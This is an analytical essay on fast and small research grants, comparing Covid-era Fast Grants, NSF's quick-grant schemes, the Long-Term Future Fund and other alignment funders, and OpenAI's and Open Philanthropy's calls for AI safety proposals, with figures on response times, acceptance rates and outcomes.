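Scientists who wanted to study Covid-19 in the spring of 2020 couldn't wait most of a year for an NIH grant. Fast Grants, a private programme, promised them an answer in 48 hours. It gave away more than $50 million, and other funders have since taken it as a model, including some in AI safety. It clearly got money to capable scientists quickly, but it is much harder to say whether quick decisions led to better science.

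### How the programme worked

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen came up with the idea for Fast Grants on a five-minute phone call in March 2020, according to *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023). They founded it with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and ran it from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jack Dorsey gave much of the money.

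The application took less than half an hour. According to Fast Grants' website, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to head an academic research group, already be working on a Covid project, need more money to finish it and be able to produce something useful within six months. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. Recipients could spend the money on any Covid research, but had to post their papers publicly before peer review and send a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph.

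The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week. Their essay *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), published by the venture capital firm a16z, describes how 20 reviewers, mostly early in their careers, judged more than 6,000 applications and funded just over 260, or about one in 23. At least three reviewers read every winning application, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. Each reviewer worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours, so each application received a combined four to eight minutes of reviewing on average.

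The programme committed about $21 million to 127 projects within days of opening, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. When Cowen informally asked some applicants how soon they expected money from elsewhere, many said four to six months. Some applicants to the programme waited longer than 48 hours for a decision. Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician in Toronto, applied on 6 April, won approval on 16 April and had the money on 20 April, according to Borthwick's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (2022). The second call, in July 2020, allowed 14 days for decisions because the obvious projects were already under way and the rest needed closer reading.

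Other funders made similar promises but did not keep them. In April 2020, UKRI, the British government's research funder, told one group of applicants that it aimed to decide within 10 days. The answer took three months, according to *Rapid response grants and disciplinary boundaries* (2020), a blog post by one of the applicants. UKRI then said it had aimed only to contact applicants within 10 working days, with a decision if possible.

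### What the money paid for

One grant went to SalivaDirect, a Yale team that showed saliva tests for Covid could work as well as nasal swabs. The largest went to the TOGETHER trial, which had tested 11 treatments by January 2022 and reported that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. Others went to laboratories that sequenced virus samples to track new variants. The founders say these grants helped increase such sequencing in the United States about sixfold around the start of 2021. By the middle of that year, about 356 papers credited Fast Grants. The founders concede that the programme didn't bring vaccines any sooner and that many of its grants seem to have led to nothing useful.

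A 48-hour funding decision also does little to speed up research if the scientist then waits months for permission to start. Fast Grants paid for several American trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them.

### What a survey of winners can show

In 2021 the founders surveyed the scientists they had funded. The a16z essay doesn't give the number of replies, but the sample must have been small because there were just over 260 grants.

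| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Spend more than a quarter of their time on grant applications | 57% |
| Would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing money freely | 78% |
| Would become more ambitious with that freedom | 81% |
| Would work outside their usual field | 62% |
| Would test more ideas that others think unlikely | 44% |
| Fast Grants sped up the work by "a few months" | 32% |
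| The work would not have happened without Fast Grants | 64% |

The first five answers, which are about science funding in general, suggest that researchers want more freedom over how they spend their money. This fits the view that freedom helped the HHMI scientists more than long grants did. But these respondents had all applied to a new programme advertised as a solution to slow funding, so they may have been more frustrated than most scientists. They were also predicting their own behaviour, like the professors Myers and Tham surveyed.

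The last two answers are about the programme itself, and the grantees gave them to their own funder. The founders don't take the 64% at face value. They think it quite possible that most of these scientists would have found the money eventually, and their best judgement is that some important work happened perhaps six months sooner. Before the results were in, one of the donors had forecast a gain of up to six to nine months, in The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*. Some recipients later won larger grants. The Canadian government's health research agency funded Maguire's study, for example. The fast grant may have made the later one possible, or the agency may have been willing to fund the study anyway.

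A survey of winners leaves out the more than 5,700 applications that failed. If most of those projects went ahead with other funding, the grants made less difference than the winners believe. The founders could use the reviewers' scores to compare applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off, as Azoulay and Li recommend. That would still measure the effect of getting a grant, while the claim is about getting one quickly. To isolate the effect of speed, a funder would have to approve a set of projects and then pay some of them, chosen at random, months later than the rest, which would have been hard to defend in a pandemic.

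The founders wrote in 2021 that they planned to look more closely at the projects, but no controlled evaluation seems to have followed. Brian Nosek heads the Center for Open Science, which received Fast Grants funding. He welcomes experiments of this kind, and told Stiffman that people have generally tried to improve science with good ideas and intentions "but without good evidence".

### The case against fast funding as the standard

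Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic but object to making it the normal way to fund science. They think wide adoption would make funding less transparent and less fair, and probably wouldn't bring the gains in creativity and efficiency that its supporters promise.

The programme's record partly supports the worry about fairness. The founders had expected to find good work outside the most prestigious universities, but a large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty, even though they didn't formally consider applicants' institutions. Edward Mills, who co-leads the TOGETHER trial, told Borthwick that Fast Grants had found people with a history of high productivity and invested in them. A reviewer who spends a few minutes on a short form will naturally rely on names she recognises, which puts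 newcomers at a disadvantage.

Slow review has the same problem, however. Science-Based Medicine's *Improving how the NIH decides which grants to fund* cites a 2022 NIH analysis in which the best-funded 10% of institutions received about 65% of the agency's money for research projects. The founders say that many of their grantees at famous universities had little or no other funding when they applied. Their essay doesn't give the exact share that went to the top twenty, so readers can't tell whether Fast Grants funding was more or less concentrated than the NIH's.

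The critics have a good point about transparency, though a funder could address much of it without slowing down. Fast Grants let recipients stay off its public list, so outsiders can't see everything it paid for. The list includes a Berkeley project led by Hsu, one of the founders. The programme may well have had proper safeguards, but a funder that decides this quickly should publish its safeguards and a complete list of grants, with the reasons for them.

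The doubt about creativity seems justified for Fast Grants itself. The programme told applicants on its website that reviewers would prefer cheap projects with quick results, and the founders say they picked "the most obvious bets". That was sensible in an emergency, when obvious projects lacked money, but it means the programme offers little evidence on whether fast review finds unusual ideas. Letting one or two enthusiastic reviewers get a project funded probably helps such ideas, but a slow funder could adopt the same rule.

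The critics are less convincing on efficiency. At half an hour each, the 6,000 applications took about 3,000 hours to write, or 12 hours for every grant awarded. If a conventional application takes 100 hours and one in five succeeds, applicants spend 500 hours for every grant awarded. Shorter forms attract more applicants and therefore more rejections, but the number of applicants would have to grow enormously to cancel out the time saved. Some of the 500 hours do improve the research, and a half-hour form loses that benefit.

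Golberg (2021) raises a related objection in *Short notice research funding calls are bad for researchers and research*, drawing on his work helping academics apply for grants. He argues that when a funder announces a call shortly before its deadline, researchers have too little time to design a good project and the competition becomes unfair. This is an objection to short deadlines more than to quick decisions, since a fund that accepts applications all year can decide in a week and still let applicants take months to prepare.

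### RAPID and EAGER

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made quick grants long before the pandemic. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let programme officers, the staff who manage NSF's grants in each field, fund short proposals without outside review. NSF later replaced the scheme with RAPID, for urgent work, and EAGER, for untested ideas. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the limits for both in December 2025.

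| | Fast Grants | RAPID | EAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest grant | $500,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Time allowed | Results within six months | One year | Two years |
| Who judges | 20 outside scientists | NSF staff | NSF staff |
| Speed | Decision promised in 2 days, later 14 | Money usually within a month | Money usually within a month |

RAPID and EAGER allowed NSF to respond to Covid much sooner than NIH did. IFP, a think tank that favours faster funding, counts more than 800 pandemic grants from NSF in 2020, worth $140 million, in *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023). NSF reviewed nearly all of them internally, whereas Congress requires NIH to seek outside review for most of its grants. NSF's pandemic grantmaking peaked in May and NIH's in September, although NIH spent about ten times as much over the year.

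But outside review doesn't have to take most of a year. One NIH programme, which helped companies produce more Covid tests, used outside experts and paid successful applicants after 35 days on average. The experts worked on it 40 hours a week for little or no pay, which a funder can hardly expect in normal times. IFP argues that skipping outside review did NSF no obvious harm, citing successes such as the Johns Hopkins dashboard of Covid cases, but admits that a few examples can't settle the question.

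The older NSF scheme has had a fuller evaluation. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, examined its 4,972 grants, which averaged less than $60,000. They surveyed more than 4,000 recipients, of whom 80% replied, interviewed NSF staff and checked reported breakthroughs against citations. They linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results, including early work on reading DNA by passing it through tiny pores. A quarter of recipients said an important reason they chose the scheme was that they feared a review panel would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or unorthodox.

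The evaluation had no control group, so it can't show how the same projects would have done under ordinary review. People disagree about whether 10% is a good sign. Wagner and Alexander thought it high for a scheme meant to take risks, and suspected that programme officers were still choosing safe projects. David Lang, who runs a foundation that makes small science grants, takes it as proof that the scheme worked extremely well. The grants often led to more research. Two thirds of recipients had used the results in a standard NSF proposal or planned to, and 73% of those who had submitted one had been funded.

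Despite these results, NSF has never used quick grants as much as it could. Its rules allowed the old scheme 5% of the budget, but a 2001 review found that it used about 0.6%. When RAPID and EAGER began in 2009, NSF's director urged staff to spend up to 5% on them. The share stayed below 3% even in 2020, according to *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024). *Micro-ARPAs* (Lang, 2024), a policy memo, puts it at roughly 2% in 2013 and barely more than 1% in recent years.

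The most likely explanation for the low use is the programme officers' workload. An officer who spends 5% of a $10 million budget on grants of the old average size has to find and approve about nine projects, while the same $500,000 would pay for one ordinary grant. Officers told Lang that small grants are hard to prioritise when larger ones carry higher stakes and get more attention. Wagner and Alexander suggest that officers may also see little reward in taking risks. Without a review panel, officers also have nobody to share the blame if a project fails. Lang proposes having some staff work only on quick grants. NSF hasn't tested this, and he concedes that the reasons for the low use remain poorly understood.

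### When speed is worth less careful selection

A funder that decides quickly will probably choose somewhat worse projects, so a quick decision is better only if delay would lose more value than the worse choices do. Suppose a careful review takes ten months and picks projects worth 100 units on average, while a quick one takes two weeks and picks projects worth 80. If a project loses 5% of its original value with each month of delay, the carefully chosen project is worth 50 by the time the money arrives and the quickly chosen one about 78. If it loses only 1% a month, the carefully chosen project is worth 90 and the quickly chosen one about 80. The two are equal when the loss is about 2% a month.

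Delays were very harmful during the pandemic because people were dying every day. Fast Grants chose scientists who could produce results almost as soon as they received money, because they had laboratories and staff and their universities generally paid their salaries. The six-month rule excluded work that might arrive too late to matter.

These conditions hold only partly for alignment research. Delay harms research on current AI models, but nobody can count the harm of a lost month the way people could count Covid deaths. Some alignment groups can switch to a new question immediately. A team that already has engineers, computing power and access to a model could start testing a new way of monitoring it within days of a grant, but a new organisation would have to hire people first. Such tests could realistically produce useful results within months, but basic theory probably wouldn't.

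Independent alignment researchers differ most from the scientists Fast Grants supported. They don't run academic groups, so its rules would have excluded them. Some have no income besides grants, so a quick answer helps them even when their research isn't urgent. Their grants also tend to be small, which limits how much a funder can lose on a bad choice. If reviewing a $20,000 application more closely would take several days of an expert's time, the funder may do better to accept a few more failures.

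## Small rolling grants to individual alignment researchers

For several years, independent alignment researchers who needed a few months' pay could apply at any time to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an effective altruism donation fund. By EA Funds' count, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. At its busiest, it answered half of its applicants within 29 days, while others waited for months.

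### What the fund paid for and who decided

Many of the grants covered one person's salary for three to twelve months. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $90,000 for six months of alignment research by someone with a strong record, and $19,020 for ten months of work in an Oxford research group. The fund often offered about 70% of what it thought the person could earn in industry. At that rate, an engineer who could earn $200,000 a year would get $70,000 for six months. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees because they pay for their own health insurance and other costs.

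Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, describes how it worked in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The managers generally worked on it 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs. By 2023, one manager normally investigated each application and Bergal checked the result. If managers disagreed, they could vote, and they leaned towards funding an application when one manager was very excited and the others neutral. Fast Grants had a similar rule.

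The table combines Bergal's figures for 2020 with those from the fund's two later reports: *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount ($m) | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 1.3 | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | over 1,000 | 327 | 12.2 | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | 5.4 | 19% |

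The managers recommended $13.0 million in the middle period, slightly more than the fund paid out. The average grant was about $37,000. Alignment researchers received only part of this money, because the fund also paid for biosecurity, forecasting and a campaign for voting reform. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a manager said the fund had no good breakdown by subject.

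### Why a median of 29 days hides long waits

Half of applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back within 29 days. Bergal put the mean at 54 days, although she calculated it over the fund's whole history and called it very unstable. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority waited a very long time.

Suppose nine people apply and wait 10, 15, 20, 25, 29, 35, 45, 90 and 217 days. The median wait is 29 days and the mean is 54. The two longest waits make up 307 of the group's 486 total days. If the last person had waited two years, the median would still be 29 days.

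The harm can also grow faster than the wait. A researcher with two months' savings can wait 29 days and lose little. By day 90 she has probably taken another job, and by day 217 she may no longer be available to accept the grant. She doesn't know at the start how long she will wait, so if cautious, she has to plan for a long delay, as the staff of NIH laboratories did when a renewal was late.

Figures for response times usually leave out applicants who are still waiting for a decision, so a long wait doesn't raise the average until the fund decides. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 commented under the fund's grant list that they had emailed twice in four months and received no reply. A manager apologised for the delay and for missing the emails.

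Bergal attributes the delays to the fund's structure and takes a fair share of the blame. In 2020 the fund ran three rounds a year with around 50 applications each, so managers could plan for a busy few weeks. She replaced the rounds with rolling applications, and believes this brought in good projects that other funders weren't open to at the time. But it also required people whose main work was elsewhere to put in steady hours and keep track of many separate deadlines.

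Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund had nine managers in mid-2023. If each worked five hours a week, together they had a little over two hours for each application, including checking references. If 90 applications arrive each month and the managers can judge only 80, the backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year, which adds a month and a half to everyone's wait.

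### The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

The pressure on the LTFF grew in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Earlier that year, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had started the FTX Future Fund, a much larger funder that promised quick decisions and relied heavily on regrantors. A regrantor who knew a promising researcher could recommend a grant without waiting for a funding round. Joel Becker, commenting on Bergal's essay, had heard a rumour that there were between 100 and 200 regrantors.

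When the exchange failed, the Future Fund's staff resigned and many of its promised grants never arrived. People who had already been paid risked having to return the money. US bankruptcy law can allow those winding up a company to reclaim payments from the two years before it failed, and all of the Future Fund's grants were made in that period. A researcher might have left her job after a quick approval, spent the grant on rent and then learned that she might owe it back. A slower funder with the same backer would have exposed her to the same risk, but because the Future Fund was so quick, many people had built their plans around a funder that was less than a year old.

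The collapse also slowed the LTFF. It received more applications, each decision mattered more because there was less money in the field, and at least one manager was busy with the aftermath. The fund raised its standard so far that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have failed to meet it. In mid-2023 it put roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that met the new standard on hold until it could raise more money. One commenter knew an applicant who hadn't heard of this policy, and suspected that it explained the delay. Some of the longest waits may therefore have fallen on people the fund wanted to support. With little effort, the fund could have told them straight away that they had passed but that the money was uncertain, so that they could look elsewhere.

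### From rolling applications to closure

Donations, which Open Philanthropy matched two for one, let the Long-Term Future Fund relax its standard again by early 2024. In 2025 the fund tried going back to rounds, with a deadline of 15 February, answers promised by 31 March and most payments expected by 30 April. It kept a fast track with a higher standard for urgent cases. That February, a reader commenting on the fund's announcement (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024) quoted a notice on the application page that the fund could not then make grants ending after 31 August 2025. A researcher paid at the end of April would have had four months of support.

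The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that many other funders had since entered the field and that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Another reason was that paying individuals instead of organisations was legally complicated. Some of the grants that most excited the fund's head created the most risk for the charity that hosted the fund, and over time he came to consider only grants the charity could comfortably handle.

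EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. The fund accepts applications at any time, started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. EA Funds wants to answer applicants quickly because those who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a safer job. It won't name a target response time until it can reliably meet one.

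The new fund has full-time staff. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, had recommended this in a comment on Bergal's essay, where she argued for hiring people with more time, even if they had less expertise. But when weaker evaluators summarised an application for Bergal, she didn't know how far to trust the summary and had to read the whole application herself. The LTFF's last head also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views of the field. Full-time staff should at least make answers more predictable, and the new fund's planned quarterly reports should show whether they do.

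### John Wentworth's six months

In late 2021 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, received $50,000 for six months of "general research". Evan Hubinger, the manager who assessed the application, noted that the grant was more open-ended than Wentworth's earlier ones and thought he was experienced enough to use the freedom well. Wentworth could switch problems when he learned something new, without asking permission. Howard Hughes investigators have much the same freedom, but the biologists in the HHMI study had five years to use it.

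The money came from a private donor on the LTFF's recommendation. The managers worried at the time that research with no fixed topic might include work that a charity isn't allowed to fund, though they intended to make similar grants themselves in future. They also referred a grant for independent study to a private donor, because the public benefit of study is sometimes hard to prove. Rules like these favour projects with a clear description and a stated benefit, even when the grantmaker would rather back a researcher and leave the topic open.

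The need to reapply limits this freedom further. A researcher on a six-month grant can apply for the next one after about five months if she expects the typical 29-day wait, but after only two if she allows for a four-month wait. By then she may have no results on a hard problem, so she has reason, as Manso's model predicts, to choose one that will give her something to show in eight weeks. She also can't assume her grant will be renewed. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund's lightly fictionalised list of applications it narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research.

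Researchers with a good reputation can sometimes get funding even when the grantmaker doubts their work or hasn't studied it closely. The LTFF supported Alexander Turner several times from 2020 onwards, even though Habryka was unexcited by his research directions. Habryka still ranked these among the fund's best recent grants, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that showed he was partly wrong. In 2023 the fund approved a further $220,000 for a full year. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to cover half her salary for two years while she worked on a mathematical theory of how learning agents behave. Habryka had engaged little with the theory and relied mainly on other people's opinions of her. Two years is long enough to attempt a hard problem, but Kosoy also had support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,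 an older alignment nonprofit, which paid the other half of her salary.

Success can make a researcher's next grant harder to get. By early 2024 the fund had raised its standard for interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) because recent advances, some by its own grantees, had attracted other funders. This was a sensible use of the fund's money, but an independent researcher who had contributed to those advances would have had to find a new funder or a new topic.

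### Regrantors, rounds and five-day decisions

Regrantors can move faster than a fund's managers partly because they don't have to answer every applicant. They choose the grants that most excite them, when they have time, whereas LTFF managers had to work through every application they received. Bergal thought the LTFF could become a group of regrantors, but guessed that it would then miss good applications that came in through the open form. A regranting programme's decision times don't include people whom no regrantor considered.

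Manifund lists its regrantors' largest grants from April 2025 to May 2026, most of them between $5,000 and $100,000. In April 2026 one regrantor gave Lyptus Research $150,000 in bridge funding across two grants. NIH laboratories found this kind of funding hard to get from their universities. Another regrantor gave $85,000 to help develop a feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI, a project that a committee might well have rejected.

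The Survival and Flourishing Fund involves more people in each decision and takes longer. Each evaluator estimates how valuable more money would be to each applicant, and software combines these estimates into a recommended allocation. Manifund once applied for up to $1.2 million, waited about five months for the result, and received $90,000. It thought the fund was unusually slow that year, with earlier rounds taking two to three months.

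For urgent cases, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gives some individuals budgets for "speculation grants", which they can approve before the round ends. In 2025, an approved request guaranteed that evaluators could consider the application in the main round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

Lightcone Commons, which took over most of the LTFF's pending applications, combines quick and slow decisions more fully. It plans a round every three months and expected the first to distribute $15 million to $25 million. According to its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, donors can also give chosen people budgets to spend without waiting for a round. If one of these budget holders pays a researcher $10,000 today and the next round awards her project $60,000, the first $10,000 of the award repays the budget holder and the researcher gets the other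 $50,000. If the round awards her nothing, she keeps the $10,000 and the budget holder has less to give next time. The researcher can therefore start immediately, while waiting for a decision on the larger sum.

BlueDot Impact's rapid grants are faster still. The first 77 totaled just over $50,000, or about $650 each, and most paid for computing. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000, with a target of deciding in about five working days. It can probably decide so quickly because it risks little on each grant and already knows many applicants from its courses.

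Fast decisions matter most for small experiments. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme that hoped eventually to answer most applicants within two weeks, warned that weeks or months of uncertainty make small experiments much more costly. If a researcher wants to run three two-week tests, each depending on the last, and waits two months for each grant, she spends six months waiting to do six weeks of work. With BlueDot, she would wait about three weeks in total. But a few hundred dollars for computing can't replace a salary, so it helps only people who already have time to do the research.

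### What came of the money

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is an outside evaluation of 23 early LTFF grants, all at least two years old at the time. Sempere searched online for each grant's results and judged them against what one might have expected.

| Outcome | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
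| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. There was little information about six others, so the share that succeeded could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Sempere followed up on some grants and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of visible output doesn't mean that a grant failed. His searches were brief, and not all of the grants were for research. He also had no comparison group, so the successful projects might have happened without the fund.

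Zhang and colleagues describe the results of several later grants, but warn that these are probably unrepresentative. The best known of these funded work on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the resulting paper. Anthropic published similar research around the same time. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote up the grant, considered the work from both groups among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher objected that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable, because only it gave others enough evidence to build on.

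Zhang said he lacked the expertise to settle the matter. If Anthropic would have published the same result anyway, the grants may have contributed more by training researchers than by producing the paper. Zhang believes Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area.

The other evidence is thinner. In 2023 an LTFF manager said the fund had published nothing on what became of people it had paid to learn new skills, although internal checks suggested the grants were often useful. The manager hoped to share figures within a few months. When EA Funds announced the closure three years later, it gave the number and value of the LTFF's grants but not how many had succeeded. BlueDot says its first 77 grants worked, but without systematic results to support this.

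Bergal accepted less public information in exchange for more grants. She stopped requiring detailed public explanations because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and she let recipients keep their grants private. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. These changes probably helped more researchers at the time, but they left later funders with less to learn from.

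### Newcomers and unusual ideas

Small grants can help people start doing alignment research. The LTFF paid $1,500 for compute so that Joshua Clymer, who had never done a technical safety project, could test whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The models did not do so reliably, and Clymer published a paper and a benchmark.

Newcomers had a better chance if someone at the fund knew them. Kagan says that managers with little time leaned heavily on personal networks, so the fund easily supported effective altruists but was much less likely to find promising outsiders. The lack of time also made ambitious new organisations harder to assess, which favoured grants to individuals. A recommendation could help a stranger get funded. Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth because Habryka, who knew little about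 Eziz, trusted Wentworth's work. Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work were significantly more successful, which gives funders a reason to prefer them. But if people must first prove themselves through unpaid work, the system favours those who can afford to do it.

The fund supported unusual ideas, and its rule of backing projects that one manager was enthusiastic about probably helped. Established researchers such as Turner and Kosoy got the most time to pursue them. In 2021 a researcher using the pseudonym Gurkenglas proposed a new way to find the separate working parts of a neural network. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed the proposal, found it somewhat speculative but thought it was worth funding for three months at $14,125, and renewing if the results showed promise. Nine months at the same rate would have cost about $28,000 more, and that difference is less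 than the fund's average grant in the following period.

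## Calls for proposals from OpenAI and Open Philanthropy

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly let researchers bring their own ideas. Two larger funders published lists of questions and invited people to work on them. OpenAI offered $10 million in December 2023, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in 2025. A list helps newcomers who don't know where to start. It also gives more weight to the funder's view of which questions matter, and if that view is wrong, many people may spend a year on the wrong problem.

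### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. Five months later the team partnered with Eric Schmidt to launch *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI particularly wanted people who had never worked on it.

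The first topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalization. People won't be able to check everything a much smarter system does, so they will be weak supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023) described the first results of studying this with existing models, using a small model to supervise a large one. Researchers trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a language task, and it got a little over 60% of the answers right. They then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on the small model's answers, errors included. GPT-4 did clearly better than the small model, though worse than when trained on correct answers. A small change that reinforced some of GPT-4's own predictions could raise its accuracy above 80%. The method worked less well for reward models, which companies use to train chatbots from human ratings.

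Burns told his audience that such experiments needed little computing power and no background in alignment. He also announced more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the topic, alongside $7 million in grants. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grant programme. The change probably suited newcomers better, since a prize pays out only after the work is done.

Despite its name, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants programme was an ordinary call with a deadline. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of the deadline. Someone with a proposal ready in mid-December could therefore wait about 13 weeks for an answer, including nine weeks for the call to close. Fast Grants, the pandemic programme, counted its 48-hour decision period from the arrival of each application.

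Jan Leike, who co-led the team, posted on X in 2024 that OpenAI had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications, for a total of $9.9 million.

| Recipients | Grants | Amount ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 22 | 5.7 |
| Graduate students | 25 | 3.6 |
| Individuals | 2 | 0.3 |
| Nonprofits | 1 | 0.25 |

The median grant was $150,000. The largest was $500,000, a quarter of the advertised maximum. Almost all the money went to people at universities, so the programme did little for the independent researchers who relied on the Long-Term Future Fund. Twenty-six of the grants, worth $5.2 million, involved weak-to-strong generalization.

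Writing so many applications took a lot of the field's time. If each took ten hours, applicants spent 27,000 hours in total, or 540 for every grant awarded. That is slightly more per grant than in the earlier example of a conventional funder with 100-hour applications, because so few applicants succeeded. Reviewers also had little time to judge each application. Reading every application once, at 15 minutes each, would have occupied four people full-time for the whole four weeks.

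OpenAI asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and for public results at the end. It left them fairly free in between, and at least one grantee also worked on topics OpenAI hadn't listed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a paper on the technical tools AI regulators would need, acknowledges a Superalignment grant to one of its authors. That author also had money from Stanford, so the grant may have made little difference to the paper. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of the 50 projects.

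### After OpenAI dissolved the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, three months after the call closed. Within days, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved their team and would fold its work into other research (Goldman, 2024). Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI's announcement of the grants names the staff who worked on it, and at least five of them had left by the end of August. Besides the two leaders, Fortune (2024) lists William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. Burns left later. OpenAI had promised grantees a shared online workspace and planned office hours with its researchers, so some grantees probably lost the people most interested in their work. A one-year fellow would still have had most of the year left.

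Grantees may have kept their funding more reliably than their contact with OpenAI's team. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but no second round seems to have followed. When a call is built around one team's questions, nobody else at the company has much reason to repeat it after the team is gone. Six months of interest from a funder is a weak basis for a student's choice of a four-year thesis topic.

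OpenAI has since supported outside researchers by contributing to the UK's Alignment Project. The money pays for more of the projects that UK AISI's reviewers had already approved. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains that its contribution creates no new selection process and doesn't influence the existing one. It also argues that outsiders should pursue ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans, which is a different aim from recruiting them to work on its own list. OpenAI still selects some outside researchers itself, through a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, 2026).

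### Too few grantmakers at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had far more money for alignment than OpenAI's programme, but too few people to give it away. Before the 2025 call, a commenter on an effective altruism forum complained that Open Philanthropy had supported surprisingly little technical safety research and had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for it. Peter Favaloro, who made grants in the area, largely agreed. He said the programme had lacked grantmaking capacity, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire, and that this had held it back for a year or two. He was setting up a new team and expected to publish an open call within months.

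Favaloro added that his colleagues had looked for opportunities they were missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. The shortage of projects and the shortage of staff to review them may be connected. Researchers have little reason to prepare a detailed proposal for a funder who may not have time to read it, and a funder who sees few proposals has less reason to hire people to read them. A funder can address both problems with a public call that commits it to providing money and attention on a known date.

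Hiring technical grantmakers remains difficult because the same people can work at AI companies. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that some of the people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at those companies and believe that work would be about as useful. A good technical grantmaker must understand the research well enough to tell a promising project from a fashionable one, and people who can do that can usually do the research too.

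Giving money to another organisation to distribute doesn't necessarily remove the bottleneck in evaluating proposals. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory, $12 million to award to academics and independent researchers. But according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, it too had limited capacity to evaluate proposals and could consider only researchers whom experts had nominated, so researchers unknown to those experts were no better off. One of the resulting grants paid for work at Berkeley that used weak-to-strong generalization, a topic OpenAI had already supported, to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs.

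### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could cover anything from access to commercial AI models to a new research organisation, and a typical project would last six months to two years. New professors could ask for money to set up a laboratory.

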